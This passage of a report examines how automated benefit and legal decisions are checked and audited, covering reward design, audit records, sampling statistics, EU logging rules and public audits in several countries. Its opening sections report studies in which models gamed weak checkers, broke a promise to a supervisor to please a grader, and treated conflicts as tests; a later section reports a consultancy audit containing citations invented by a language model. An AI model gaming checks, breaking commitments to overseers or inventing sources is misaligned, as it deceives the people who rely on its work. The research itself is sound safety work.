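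To expose this, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and tested the same answer again. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list of names does not. GPT-5 mini produced no such lists at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. The researchers then trained two copies of another model. The copy trained with the weaker checker increasingly took the shortcut, while the copy trained with renamed trains hardly ever did.

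The equivalent for German deadlines would be a program that stored the dates from the commentary's worked examples with their correct answers. It could pass every test in the set but fail on any other date. Heydari and Leowald's design offers some protection because it also scores whether the code's structure follows the statute's.

### Siding with the grader

Training on a checker may also affect how a model behaves when it faces other checkers. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents claimed that the automated grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences.

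Each copy then got a coding task that it could complete only with a certain editing tool, and had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. In tests of coding style, later versions also sided more with the grader against users and leadership.

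This evidence comes from a single run without safety training, and mostly from short programming tasks. The increase was weak or uncertain in some tests. The evidence still justifies caution about legal checks. If an agent looks for exceptions to a rule only because it expects a checker to look for them, a good score from that checker doesn't show how the agent will behave when nobody is checking.

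### Keeping a check out of training

A developer can keep one check out of training and use it only to test the finished model. Arunkumar and colleagues' exact measure exposed the padding this way, and renaming the trains exposed the lists. In mathematics, *From Accuracy to Robustness* describes using GPT-4o as a separate grader at each stage of training. A gap between GPT-4o's scores and the training reward would show that the model was exploiting the reward.

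None of these experiments involved statutes. Arunkumar and colleagues also had a perfect second check, which is rarely possible in law. Two checks built on the same faulty encoding would make the same mistakes. Checking against independent records, such as the Korean companies' statements about their status, reduces this problem, but it tests only outcomes, not reasons.

A model that tries to please graders may also recognise a reserved check as a test, as Højmark and colleagues' results suggest. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader's preference and the user's as a test and wrote the code the user would want. A reserved check is therefore more convincing if its cases look like the agency's ordinary work. It also becomes less useful if developers keep choosing the model version that scores best on it, because this selection shapes the model much as training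 would.

Some checks are just as reliable after a model has been trained to pass them. If a quotation matches its source, it is accurate even if the model was rewarded for matching it. Likewise, a solver's proof that a deadline follows from the encoded rules remains valid. Training weakens a check as evidence when the check is a proxy for something harder to measure, as when a consistency test is used to judge whether a model decided for lawful reasons.

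Developers can look for this problem before training begins. Arunkumar and colleagues wrote sample explanations with known flaws and measured how often each checker scored the worse of two explanations higher. The checker that looked only at the decision did no better than chance, and the one that rewarded sufficient facts was wrong 21% of the time. Together with a short trial run, this test predicted which kind of failure each reward would cause. A welfare office could run a similar test on sample letters, including the refusal over the bicycle, and reject any checker that scored that refusal as highly as a lawful decision.

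## What must be recorded for a later audit to work?

Some unlawful decisions will get past every check, so auditors have to be able to find them later. The agency has to save the records auditors will need when it makes each decision, because nobody can recreate most of those records years later.

### The audit, step by step

An audit of an agent that decides CalFresh claims could go as follows.

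| Step | What the auditor does | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Legal standard | Sets out the law that should have governed the decisions | Dated copies of statutes, regulations, court rulings and official letters |
| 2. Full list | Obtains every decision from the period | Case register, and a separate count to compare it with |
| 3. Sample | Picks cases at random | The list, and the random numbers used |
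| 4. Reconstruction | Establishes the facts and point-in-time law for each case | The claimant's documents, with dates, and the inputs the agent received |
| 5. Re-performance | Decides each case without seeing the original result | The file from step 4 |
| 6. Cause | Works out what went wrong in each faulty decision | Program or model version, prompts, retrieved texts with dates, intermediate steps, changes by staff |
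| 7. Tracing | Finds everyone else affected by the same error | The records from steps 4 and 6 for every case, in searchable form |
| 8. Correction | Orders or recommends new decisions and repayments | Payments made, and the reasons sent to each person |

The legal standard determines what counts as an error. An auditor who took that standard from the Robodebt department's own instructions would have averaged people's incomes too, and found nothing wrong. An auditor who checked early Universal Credit decisions against the text of regulation 54 alone would have approved the awards that the Upper Tribunal later overturned.

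The list has to include claims that ended without a decision. If a county deletes a claim when the applicant gives up, no sample will include people who gave up because the agent wrongly discouraged them. Comparing the list with a separate count, such as the number of applications received, can reveal missing cases.

The cause of an error determines who else an auditor should look for. Suppose a county refused a woman who earns $1,800 a month and is exempt because she has received California's brochure. If the encoded rules left out the exemption, the auditor should look for every exempt household with an income between $1,354 and $2,082. If a caseworker forgot to record the brochure, the auditor should start with that caseworker's other files. The agent may instead have had the right rule and facts but ignored the exemption, or an official may have overruled a correct draft. With only the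 refusal letter, an auditor could correct her case but would struggle to find others who were refused for the same reason.

The agency should save the full text of each document the agent retrieved, because a title may not be enough to identify the document. California's 2014 letter and its 2015 correction, for example, have the same title. The agency should also keep the agent's original draft and a record of each change staff made, including who made it and why. The agent's intermediate steps are worth keeping too, although they may not show how it actually reached its conclusion.

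### Running the decision again

An auditor who runs the same version of a rule program on the same inputs will get the same answer and execution trace. If the result differs, the records are incomplete or somebody has altered something. Running the program takes very little computing time, so the auditor can repeat all of an agency's decisions, not just a sample. After fixing an error in the rules, the agency can run the corrected program on every saved case and list the people whose results change.

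The rerun will also repeat any mistake in the encoding, so the auditor still has to read the law and the file to tell whether the decision was right.

Rerunning a language model is less informative, because models usually choose each word partly at random. If an agent refuses the same claim in 14 of 20 runs, the best estimate of its refusal rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. Such a result would be a serious finding, because it would show that the claimant's outcome depended partly on luck, but it would not show what happened in the original run.

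*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difficulty of auditing decisions that involve chance with a coin that lands heads 99 times out of 100. If a decision depended on the coin and it came up tails, nobody could show that the result was improper, because tails sometimes happens. A dishonest official could also flip the coin repeatedly and keep the result they wanted. A computer can do this thousands of times in minutes, so the log should record every run, including those the agency discarded.

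Kroll and colleagues propose that the software calculate all its random choices from one recorded number, called a seed, so that anyone with the seed can replay the decision. To stop an agency from choosing a convenient seed, they suggest combining a random value from a trusted outside body with something the agency can't change, such as the applicant's social security number. Insiders do exploit weak designs. An employee of an American lottery association, for example, was convicted of tampering with the computer that controlled its draws and buying winning tickets.

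An agency that runs its own fixed copy of a language model could record seeds, but it would also have to preserve the software and hardware settings, because tiny rounding differences can change a word and then everything after it. An agency that uses a model through a provider rarely has this control. Providers also withdraw old models, which makes a rerun impossible, and the model name in a log may not identify the version. In Simpson and colleagues' tests, a model's score changed within weeks while its name stayed the same.

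Kroll and colleagues also warn that changing a system's inputs and watching its outputs is the weakest way to study it. An auditor may see that a different address changes the result without learning why. Once a model has been withdrawn, the auditor can't do even this and has only the saved records. They can still decide each sampled case from the file and estimate how often the agent was wrong. But to find the other people affected, somebody would have to search for cases with similar features and reread them.

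### Sealing the program in advance

An agency that keeps its own records can also alter them. Publishing the program would be one safeguard, but Kroll and colleagues point out that this is sometimes undesirable. If a tax authority published the signs it uses to choose returns for inspection, tax cheats would avoid those signs. Publication also wouldn't prove that the authority had used the published program in any particular case.

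They propose that the agency make a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. A common way to make one is to combine the program *P* with a random key *r* and calculate a short code:

`c = H(r, P)`

*H* is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a code of fixed length. Nobody can feasibly work out the program from the code, or find a different program and key that produce the same code. The agency publishes the code, *c*, before it decides any cases, perhaps in a newspaper. If a dispute arises, the agency gives the program, *P*, and the key, *r*, to a court, which repeats the calculation. If somebody had since changed $2,082 to $2,028 in the program, the codes would not match.

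The agency can make similar commitments to the facts and result of each case. It can then use a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement without revealing the information behind it. Kroll and colleagues give the example of two millionaires who want the richer one to pay for lunch. The method lets them find out who is richer without either learning how much the other has.

For the man in San Diego, the county would make commitment A to its program, B to his file and C to the refusal. The proof would show that program A, applied to file B, gives result C. Anyone could check this without seeing the program or learning what he earned. If A was the same in every case, the county used the same program for everyone. If the county published A before people applied, it could not have adjusted the rules after seeing who they were.

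Kroll and colleagues call this procedural regularity. It rules out favouritism and later tampering, but they acknowledge that proving software matches its specification is no evidence that the specification is lawful. Robodebt's designers, for example, could have sealed the averaging formula in July 2015 and then proved, for every debt, that they had applied it correctly.

The proof doesn't show that the facts are true, either. If the county had recorded the wrong hours for the man's job, it could still have proved that it applied the right program to them. The legal scholar Pauline Kim argues in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017) that technical tools alone can't prevent discriminatory outcomes, because the causes of bias often lie in society and not in the code. A program that requires the same documents from everyone may refuse more people from a group whose employers rarely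 issue payslips.

The method also has practical limits. An agency could publish a code that it can't open later, or claim to have lost the key. A court would know that something was wrong but not what, though it could assume the worst. The method has to be designed into the system from the start, and the proofs can require a lot of computing. An agency that uses a provider's language model doesn't have a copy of the model to seal, so the provider would have to make the commitment.

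Commitments could also protect the audit itself. The agency would first publish a commitment to its full list of decisions, and the auditor would then choose the sample using dice rolled in public. This would prevent the agency from removing embarrassing cases after learning which ones the auditor had picked, and the auditor from redrawing the sample until it looked good.

### How much a sample can prove

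If an agency decides a share *p* of its cases wrongly, the chance that a random sample of 300 contains no errors is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. An auditor who finds none can ask how large *p* could be before such a clean sample became unlikely. Taking 5% as the cut-off gives

`(1 − p)^300 = 0.05`

`p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099`

so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. A handy shortcut is to divide 3 by the size of the sample.

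If an agency gets 0.5% of its decisions wrong, the chance that a random sample of 300 contains no errors is 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 22%. More than one audit in five would therefore find nothing, even if the agency had made a million decisions and got 5,000 of them wrong.

| True error rate | Wrong decisions in a million | Chance that 300 cases contain no errors | Cases needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
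|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 5% | About 300 |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 22% | About 600 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 74% | About 3,000 |

The size of the sample matters much more than the share of cases it covers. A sample of 300 is about as informative for a county with 20,000 decisions as for a state with a million.

These figures assume that the auditor recognises every error. An auditor who notices four in five errors could conclude only that the rate is below about 1.24%. An auditor who misreads the law in the same way as the agency will miss the resulting errors, however many cases they examine.

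Errors that affect a small group are especially easy to miss. Suppose 1% of a million claimants depend on an unusual exemption, and the agent wrongly refuses one in five of them. That makes 2,000 wrong decisions, but an overall error rate of only 0.2%. A random sample of 300 claimants would include about three people from the group and would have a 55% chance of containing no errors. If the auditor instead drew 14 cases from the group, the chance of finding at least one error would be about 96%.

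To estimate the overall rate from separate samples, the auditor weights each group's rate by the group's share of all decisions. Here that gives 1% of 20%, plus 99% of the rate among everyone else.

The auditor has to know which groups to separate. The law's exceptions and transitional provisions are a good starting point, but they would not have identified people like Danielle Johnson, whose payday fell at the end of her assessment period. Complaints and appeals can reveal groups that the statute doesn't mention.

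The records also have to show who belongs to each group, which is difficult for sensitive characteristics such as ethnicity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act in July, lets organisations that use AI systems process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They have to delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. An agency that expects later audits should therefore save its results and methods before deleting the data.

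### The right to an explanation in Europe

Under the GDPR, people in the EU can already demand an explanation of some automated decisions. The leading case began when an Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was in fact good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case.

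The EU's highest court ruled on 27 February 2025 that the organisation responsible for an automated decision must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person affected can understand which of their data it used, and how. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), handing over an algorithm is not enough, but it may be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. In May 2025 an Austrian court gave a credit agency four weeks to supply an explanation that met this standard (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*).

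An agency could meet this standard fairly easily with a rule program and saved inputs. If the ruling applied in San Diego, the county could tell the man that his income was $596.41 over the exemption's ceiling, and that he would have passed with the brochure and an income at least that much lower. With a language model, the agency would have to run the case many times at different incomes and report how often the result changed. A zero-knowledge proof would not meet the standard by itself, because it hides the rule and the data that the person is entitled to understand. But if a company showed its program to a court in confidence, a commitment would let the court confirm that the company had used that program.

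This right covers only decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Rijo notes that, under European regulators' guidelines, a "token review" doesn't count as involvement. The Court of Justice also ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning might apply to an agent's drafts if officials almost always approve them.

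### Logging under the AI Act

The AI Act sets more specific duties for "high-risk" systems, but most of these duties don't apply yet. High-risk systems include those that assess eligibility for public benefits or help judges apply the law.

| Article | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers must build systems that log events automatically | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits; 2 August 2028 for systems covered by product-safety law |
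| 19 | Providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months | Same dates |
| 26 | Organisations using the systems must do the same, and in listed uses must tell people that a system is helping to decide about them | Same dates |
| 86 | Organisations using the systems must explain certain decisions to the people affected | 2 August 2026, though its practical effect is unclear |

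The first three duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. Systems already in use when the rules begin to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits office that introduces an agent in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore operate without the required logs for almost three years.

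Logs that meet the requirements of Article 12 of the EU AI Act may still not be enough for an audit. The article requires logs that help people identify risks and monitor the system (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). It lists specific contents, such as the time of each use and the database searched, only for remote biometric identification. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act doesn't specify what data to record for other systems. A benefits office might comply with Article 12 without saving the text of the rules its agent retrieved.

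The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short. The Upper Tribunal's 2023 ruling on Universal Credit concerned a decision from February 2020, and by the time of the ruling an agency that kept logs for only six months could have deleted them all. Both activeMind.legal's *Article 19* and the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* reproduce wording that requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", so a benefits office should probably keep logs at least until the time for appeals has passed.

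Article 86 is broader than the GDPR in one respect, because it covers systems that assist a human decision-maker. Metikoš and van Domselaar consider this important for courts, where judges mostly use AI for support. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

Lawmakers did not postpone Article 86 of the Act. The law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that the remaining provisions, apart from those postponed, began to apply on 2 August 2026. But the right in Article 86 depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then.

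Ordinary rule-based programs may be exempt from all of these duties. The AI Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its preamble excludes those that only carry out rules written entirely by people. The boundary is uncertain, since the European Union's 2026 amendment lists expert systems among the types of AI that inspectors may have to assess. But a simple formula like Robodebt's would probably fall outside the Act, so the Act's logging rules would not have required the department to keep records of the averaging.

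## What have audits of automated legal decisions found?

Public reviews have found several automated systems unlawful, usually years after people first lost money. Most reviewers compared the system's rules with the law or started from complaints, and few re-decided a random sample of cases.

### Nine Dutch algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit is an independent body that examines how the central government spends money and carries out policy. It can demand records but can only recommend changes. Its *Understanding algorithms* (2021) set out a framework for auditing algorithms and criticised agencies for designing them around the government's interests instead of citizens'.

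The following year, the Court of Audit applied the framework to nine algorithms, and six failed (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). The nine included a program that sends traffic fines to the right address and one that helps award housing benefit. The failures left the government open to bias, data leaks and unauthorised access.

*An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) explains that the auditors chose the nine algorithms through a risk analysis. The results are therefore weak evidence of what share of all government algorithms would fail. Under the framework, auditors mainly check whether an agency manages an algorithm properly, for example whether someone is responsible for it and who can change it. They can do this without deciding any claims again, so a failed test doesn't show how many people received a wrong decision,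 or for how long.

Switching an algorithm off has drawbacks too. The Social Insurance Bank had stopped using one that assessed applications for personal care budgets. The Court of Audit pointed out that staff then have more manual work and receive fewer warnings of possible misuse.

In October 2024, two years after the first audit, the court published a wider review of 433 AI systems that the government was using or had tested. Agencies had not properly assessed the risks of about half, and only 5% appeared in the official register of algorithms, according to DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). That July, the privacy regulator had warned that agencies still widely used discriminatory algorithms (DutchNews' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data*, 2024).

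### The childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch had a strong reason to worry about such algorithms. In 2012 the tax authority told Chermaine Leysner to pay back all the childcare allowance she had received since 2008, as Politico's *Netherlands* (2022) recounts. The same scandal harmed tens of thousands of families, many of them poor or from ethnic minorities. In 2019 the public learned that the authority had used a self-learning algorithm to score claimants' risk of fraud. A low income or a second nationality raised the score.

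The authority introduced this algorithm in 2013, so it can't have caused Leysner's first demand. Much of the harm came from how officials and judges read the law. Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs themselves, and those who couldn't prove they had paid their full share could lose the whole year's allowance, even if the missing amount was small. The highest administrative court upheld this all-or-nothing reading until October 2019. An auditor who tested only the algorithm would have missed this problem, and one who checked the repayment demands against the court's rulings would have approved many of them.

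The National Ombudsman criticised the tax authority's treatment of one group of parents in 2017 and recommended compensation, but a full inquiry came only after pressure from parents, journalists and a few members of parliament. In 2020 a parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials under oath. Its December report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, blamed the tax authority, ministers, Parliament and the administrative courts. The government promised affected families €30,000 each and resigned in January 2021.

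### One word in an Australian statute

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework cuts the benefits of unemployed people who miss appointments or don't apply for enough jobs. People who repeatedly miss these obligations enter a "penalty zone", where the first failure without a reasonable excuse costs them a week's payment and the second costs two weeks'. After a third, they lose the benefit and have to wait four weeks before claiming again. At 2025 rates, that wait costs them at least A$1,430.

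An official decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If not, the official recorded the failure, and the computer cancelled the payment:

`cancel if third failure in the penalty zone and no reasonable excuse`

Until April 2022 the program matched the law, which said that the decision-maker "must" cancel. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so officials also had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate, for instance when someone missed a morning appointment but came later that day. Nobody changed the program, and officials did not consider this.

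The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that the automated cancellations of 964 job seekers' payments were unlawful. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paused these cancellations in July 2024, but another 45 people then lost their payments automatically under a related section of the law. The total of 1,009 in Information Age's *Govt system cancelled 1,009 job seekers' benefits* includes both groups.

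It isn't clear how many of these people would have kept their benefits under a lawful process. An official who considered the circumstances might still have cancelled some of the payments, but no official made those decisions, so the records don't contain them.

Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, nearly caught the mistake before the law passed. When the department showed it a draft of the bill in April 2021, the agency asked about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet. After the meeting, the department wrote that the bill was supposed to support existing processes, not change them, and the agency raised no further concerns. Inside the department, policy staff assumed that the lawyers understood the automation, and the lawyers assumed that policy staff understood the amendment.

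The Ombudsman concluded that routine quality checks were unlikely to have found the error. The department tested whether the software followed its business rules, and it did. Services Australia checked whether decisions had support in legislation, but its staff already believed that the automatic cancellations had that support.

The Ombudsman can investigate on his own initiative and declare that an agency has acted contrary to law, but like the Dutch auditors, he can only recommend remedies. The department told his office about the cancellations in late 2024, months after it had paused them, and the Australian Council of Social Service complained to him in December 2024. The department accepted all the recommendations in his first report (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, *Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report*, 2025). In his media release on that report,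 the Ombudsman said a second would examine whether the process was fair and whether the agencies were compensating people properly. The department also accepted the recommendations addressed to it in the second report, in December 2025 (*Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report*, 2025).

A department that accepts a recommendation may still not act on it. The 2022 Act also required the department's head to issue a set of digital protections for job seekers. These still did not exist when the Ombudsman first reported, more than three years later.

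### An audit with invented sources

The department also paid the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system between December 2024 and June 2025. Deloitte examined whether the rules in the code could be traced to law and policy, according to Austaxpolicy's *Final Report Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review*. Deloitte concluded that the system's logic did not match the policy or the intent of the legislation, and that nobody could vouch for the system's decisions.

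The department's copy of Deloitte's *Independent Review of Targeted Compliance Framework* lists a review of academic literature on administrative law among its methods. Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that some of the literature did not exist. The report credited the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford with a book she had not written. It also included an invented quotation from a judge in *Amato*, the Federal Court case about Robodebt.

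The department replaced the report with a corrected version in October 2025. On its website, it described the changes as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". Deloitte disclosed in the new version that it had used a language model, GPT-4o, and it repaid part of its fee of about A$440,000. The department maintained that the findings and recommendations had not changed. In February 2026 it published another corrected version of the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review*.

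The invented sources don't discredit what Deloitte learned from staff interviews or from the software itself. But a false quotation about the law could lead an auditor to condemn a lawful rule or approve an unlawful one, so somebody should check the legal citations in an audit as carefully as those in the decisions it covers. Here, looking up the book and the quotation would have been enough to catch the errors.

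The Ombudsman cited Deloitte's findings as support in August 2025, before the corrections, but his conclusion rests on the wording of the Act and would stand without those findings. An automated review can also misread a correct figure. In his report, the footnote marker "2" comes straight after the number 964, so software that extracts the text can read it as 9,642 people.

### Michigan's fraud findings

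Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013. When a claimant's records conflicted with an employer's, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account that the claimant no longer used. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, the system could find them guilty of fraud without any official looking at the case. It also spread quarterly earnings evenly across weeks, much as Robodebt spread annual earnings across fortnights.

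The penalty was four times the disputed benefit. Someone accused of wrongly receiving $3,000 could therefore owe $15,000 in repayment and penalties, plus interest. The state collected some of these debts by seizing wages and tax refunds.

The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015, the year claimants and a union sued in federal court. It then reviewed old cases, reversing 93% of an initial group of 22,427 automated findings. A larger review, which it finished in 2017, gave these results.

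| How the agency had made the finding | Cases reviewed | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

This review came closer than any of the others to full re-performance. It covered whole groups of cases instead of a sample, so chance had little effect on the error rates. Self-review would normally make the results suspect, but an agency has little reason to exaggerate its own mistakes. Human involvement was clearly not enough of a safeguard, though the two groups may also have contained different kinds of cases.

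The agency refunded money to people it had wrongly accused, but some had lost much more than the refunds covered. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that they could seek damages for violations of their constitutional right to due process. The state agreed to pay $20 million that October, nine years after MiDAS began.

### South Africa's bank checks

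South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults with little or no income. It pays R370 a month, about US$23. Since April 2022, people have had to apply online, and software has checked their details against government databases and their bank accounts. Anyone with an income above the limit, now R624 a month, is ineligible.

The bank check counted every deposit as income, and its result took priority when the databases disagreed with it. If a woman with no job received R700 from her brother to buy medicine for their mother, the software would refuse her the grant that month. She could appeal but not submit new evidence, so she could not show what the money was for.

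The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged these rules in court in July 2023. They submitted statements from 79 grant applicants, according to the Institute for Economic Justice. In January 2025 the High Court ruled in their favour on most points. Judge Twala (2025), in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, held that "income" means money a person regularly receives from work, business or investments. Support from others counts only if it is regular and the person has a legal right to it. The two rules compare as follows:

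`Software: refuse if all deposits this month > R624`

`Court: refuse if regular income and support owed by right > R624`

The brother's R700 counts under the first rule but not under the second.

Besides correcting the definition, Twala struck down the regulations that authorised the database and bank checks, along with the online-only rule and the ban on new evidence in appeals. The databases were out of date. The government had argued that applicants should keep their own entries current, which Twala called absurd because the databases belong to the government. He also concluded that the government was using the checks to save money by excluding people who qualified.

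The National Treasury had replied that a grant on this scale needs protection against fraud, that no other method shows people's income as reliably, and that a broader appeal process could correct mistakes. Twala accepted the need for safeguards and upheld two questions on the application form about how people support themselves, which the applicants had wanted struck down. But he held that safeguards must be reasonable, and that a fully automated check is unreasonable if it ignores the purpose of a payment.

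### How many people did the vetting exclude?

The South African court did not review a sample of cases, so nobody knows how many refusals were wrong. The applicants cited a 2021 estimate that the system falsely rejected 35% of eligible people, or 4.5 million out of 13 million. Researchers inferred that rate from the age of the government's employment data and how often people change jobs. At the appeal hearing, the applicants put the database error rate at 33% and said that 99% of appeals failed, according to allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026). The 99% figure suggests that appeals were a poor way to find mistakes, as expected if they relied on the same data, but it doesn't prove that the original refusals were wrong.

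Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) attributes a sharp fall in the number of recipients to the new digital process, but the figures in the judgment are less clear. Mark Gaffley, who wrote the piece, works for the Global Center on AI Governance, which the appeal court admitted as a friend of the court, an outside party that offers legal arguments.

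| Month | Applications | Approvals | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | 15.8 million | 10.9 million | 69% |
| April 2022 | 8.1 million | 5.6 million | 69% |
| March 2023 | 14 million | 8.3 million | 59% |

Approvals halved in April 2022 because applications halved, not because the system rejected a larger share. Having to apply online may have deterred some people, but the government also cut the income limit from R595 to R350 that month. The lower approval rate in 2023 is better evidence of harsh vetting, because the limit had risen to R624 by then, though the mix of applicants may also have changed.

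The judgment also needs checking. Twala criticises the government for budgeting for only 10.5 million people when 18.3 million qualify, but the 2024/25 budget he mentions, R33.6 billion, would pay for only about 7.6 million people at R370 a month. The mistake doesn't undermine his conclusion, since the shortfall was larger than he said.

### Waiting for the appeal

Twala ordered the government to produce plans within four months for raising the grant and for paying approved applicants on time. The government appealed instead, with his permission (GroundUp's *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*). In South Africa, an appeal normally suspends the court's order.

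The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, reports that the judges asked whether people too poor to buy a phone should have to apply online. The Treasury warned that the High Court's order could cost up to R139 billion a year. Damons (2026), in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*, reports that the appeal court had not ruled by 25 November. About 8 million people receive the grant, and the government has put off a permanent replacement until the court rules.

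### How long did people wait?

The table counts from the earliest known harm to the main official finding.

| Case | Harm began | Main finding | Delay | Who pushed for the review | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits | 2012 or earlier | December 2020 | At least 8 years | Parents, journalists and members of parliament | Compensation, and the government resigned |
| Michigan's MiDAS | October 2013 | 2017 | About 4 years | Claimants and a union | Refunds, then a $20 million settlement |
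| Australia's compliance framework | April 2022 | August 2025 | 3 years and 4 months | The department's disclosure and a welfare organisation | Cancellations paused in July 2024 |
| South Africa's grant | April 2022 | January 2025 | 2 years and 9 months | A think tank and a campaign group | None yet, because of the appeal |

South African applicants got the fastest ruling but have not yet benefited from it. In Australia, the department recognised the problem and stopped the cancellations more than a year before the Ombudsman reported. He still found that it had taken too long to act.

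The people who lost money rarely had the means to force a review on their own. They needed a union, a newspaper or a campaign group to collect their cases, and a small group with an unusual problem may never get such help.

### Do audits come too late?

Audits can come too late, since a refund in 2017 doesn't undo an eviction in 2014. They also depend on political will, because auditors and ombudsmen usually can't enforce their findings, and a government that loses in court can appeal for years. The Dutch Ombudsman's 2017 report should have been enough to start a serious investigation of the childcare cases, but Parliament's inquiry didn't report until three years later.

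Some unlawful policies can pass every technical check. South Africa's regulations expressly authorised bank verification. An execution trace for the woman with the R700 deposit could cite the right regulation, and a second team that encoded the same regulation might well have produced the same refusal. To find the policy unlawful, someone had to compare the regulation with the Constitution and have the power to strike it down.

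That reply is weaker for Australia's compliance framework, where no court had to overturn anything because Parliament had already changed the law. If the line of code that cancelled payments had cited the section it implemented, the department could have flagged it for legal review as soon as the amendment passed. A lawyer could then have compared the word "may" in the law with the automatic cancellation and caught the error before anyone lost a payment.

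It is less clear how well audits will work for language models. The systems in these four cases used fixed rules or statistical risk scores, and as of early December 2026 there seems to have been no comparable public audit of a language model that decides benefit claims. The Ombudsman was able to declare a whole group of Australian cancellations unlawful because the same faulty rule had produced them all. A reviewer of a language model's decisions might have to reread each case.

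## Who has the authority to say what the encoded law means?

Software had been applying one meaning of "income" to South Africa's relief grant for almost three years when a judge ruled that the word meant something else. Legislators leave many such questions open, and somebody has to answer them before a program can run. Often it is a programmer who doesn't realise they are legal questions.

### Small choices in French housing benefits

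In 2022 France was paying about €18 billion a year in housing benefits to more than 5.5 million recipients. The national family benefits fund, CNAF, calculates these benefits with a program called Cristal, which dates from about 1997, and a newer one written in a proprietary language.

Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani (2022), in *Règles, calcul et politique*, wanted to compare these programs with the law. CNAF had published Cristal's code, but the researchers found it illegible, and the newer program was secret. So they wrote their own version in Catala. A lawyer and a programmer worked side by side for 50 hours, and legal research and other programming took another 120. The result turned 106 pages of law into 7,000 lines of code. The researchers also interviewed ten officials from the ministries that write the rules and supervise CNAF.

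They found that programmers' choices had affected the forms claimants fill in. One question asks for the date of a child's conception, which is medical information, probably because that date makes the calculation easier. Another choice simplifies the claimant's family situation in a way that could confuse people. In a borderline case between two kinds of housing benefit, the result favours the claimant, possibly without anyone having noticed. *Rules, Computation and Politics*, a paper from the same project, attributes such choices to developers and sorts them into imprecision, simplification and "invisibilization". These choices are minor compared with Robodebt's averaging, but it seems unlikely that any legislator decided to ask claimants for a conception date.

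The ministries were not in a good position to catch any of this, because they had no access to CNAF's source code and lacked the expertise to inspect it. CNAF itself chose the improvement targets that the ministries set for it. At the housing ministry, engineers rather than lawyers write the calculation rules. If CNAF reports that it can't implement a rule, the ministry rewrites it, so the software also shapes the regulation.

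The official texts also had mistakes. One order gave an amount as €459 instead of €59.47, and a table of figures was missing. A new order corrected both problems in July 2022. Until then, a programmer who noticed the wrong amount had to choose between the text in force and the amount the ministry obviously meant.

### Four arrangements

Governments can divide the authority over an encoding in several ways.

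| Arrangement | Who answers for the reading | If text and code conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Officials encode, and courts correct them | The agency and its minister | The text prevails, but only after somebody appeals |
| The agency publishes its code | The agency and its minister | The text prevails, and outsiders can find the conflict without waiting for a refusal |
| Drafters write the text and the code together | The minister who proposes the bill, and the legislature that passes the text | The text prevails, though a court might treat the code as evidence of what the drafters meant |
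| The legislature enacts the code | The legislature | The code prevails, unless it violates the constitution |

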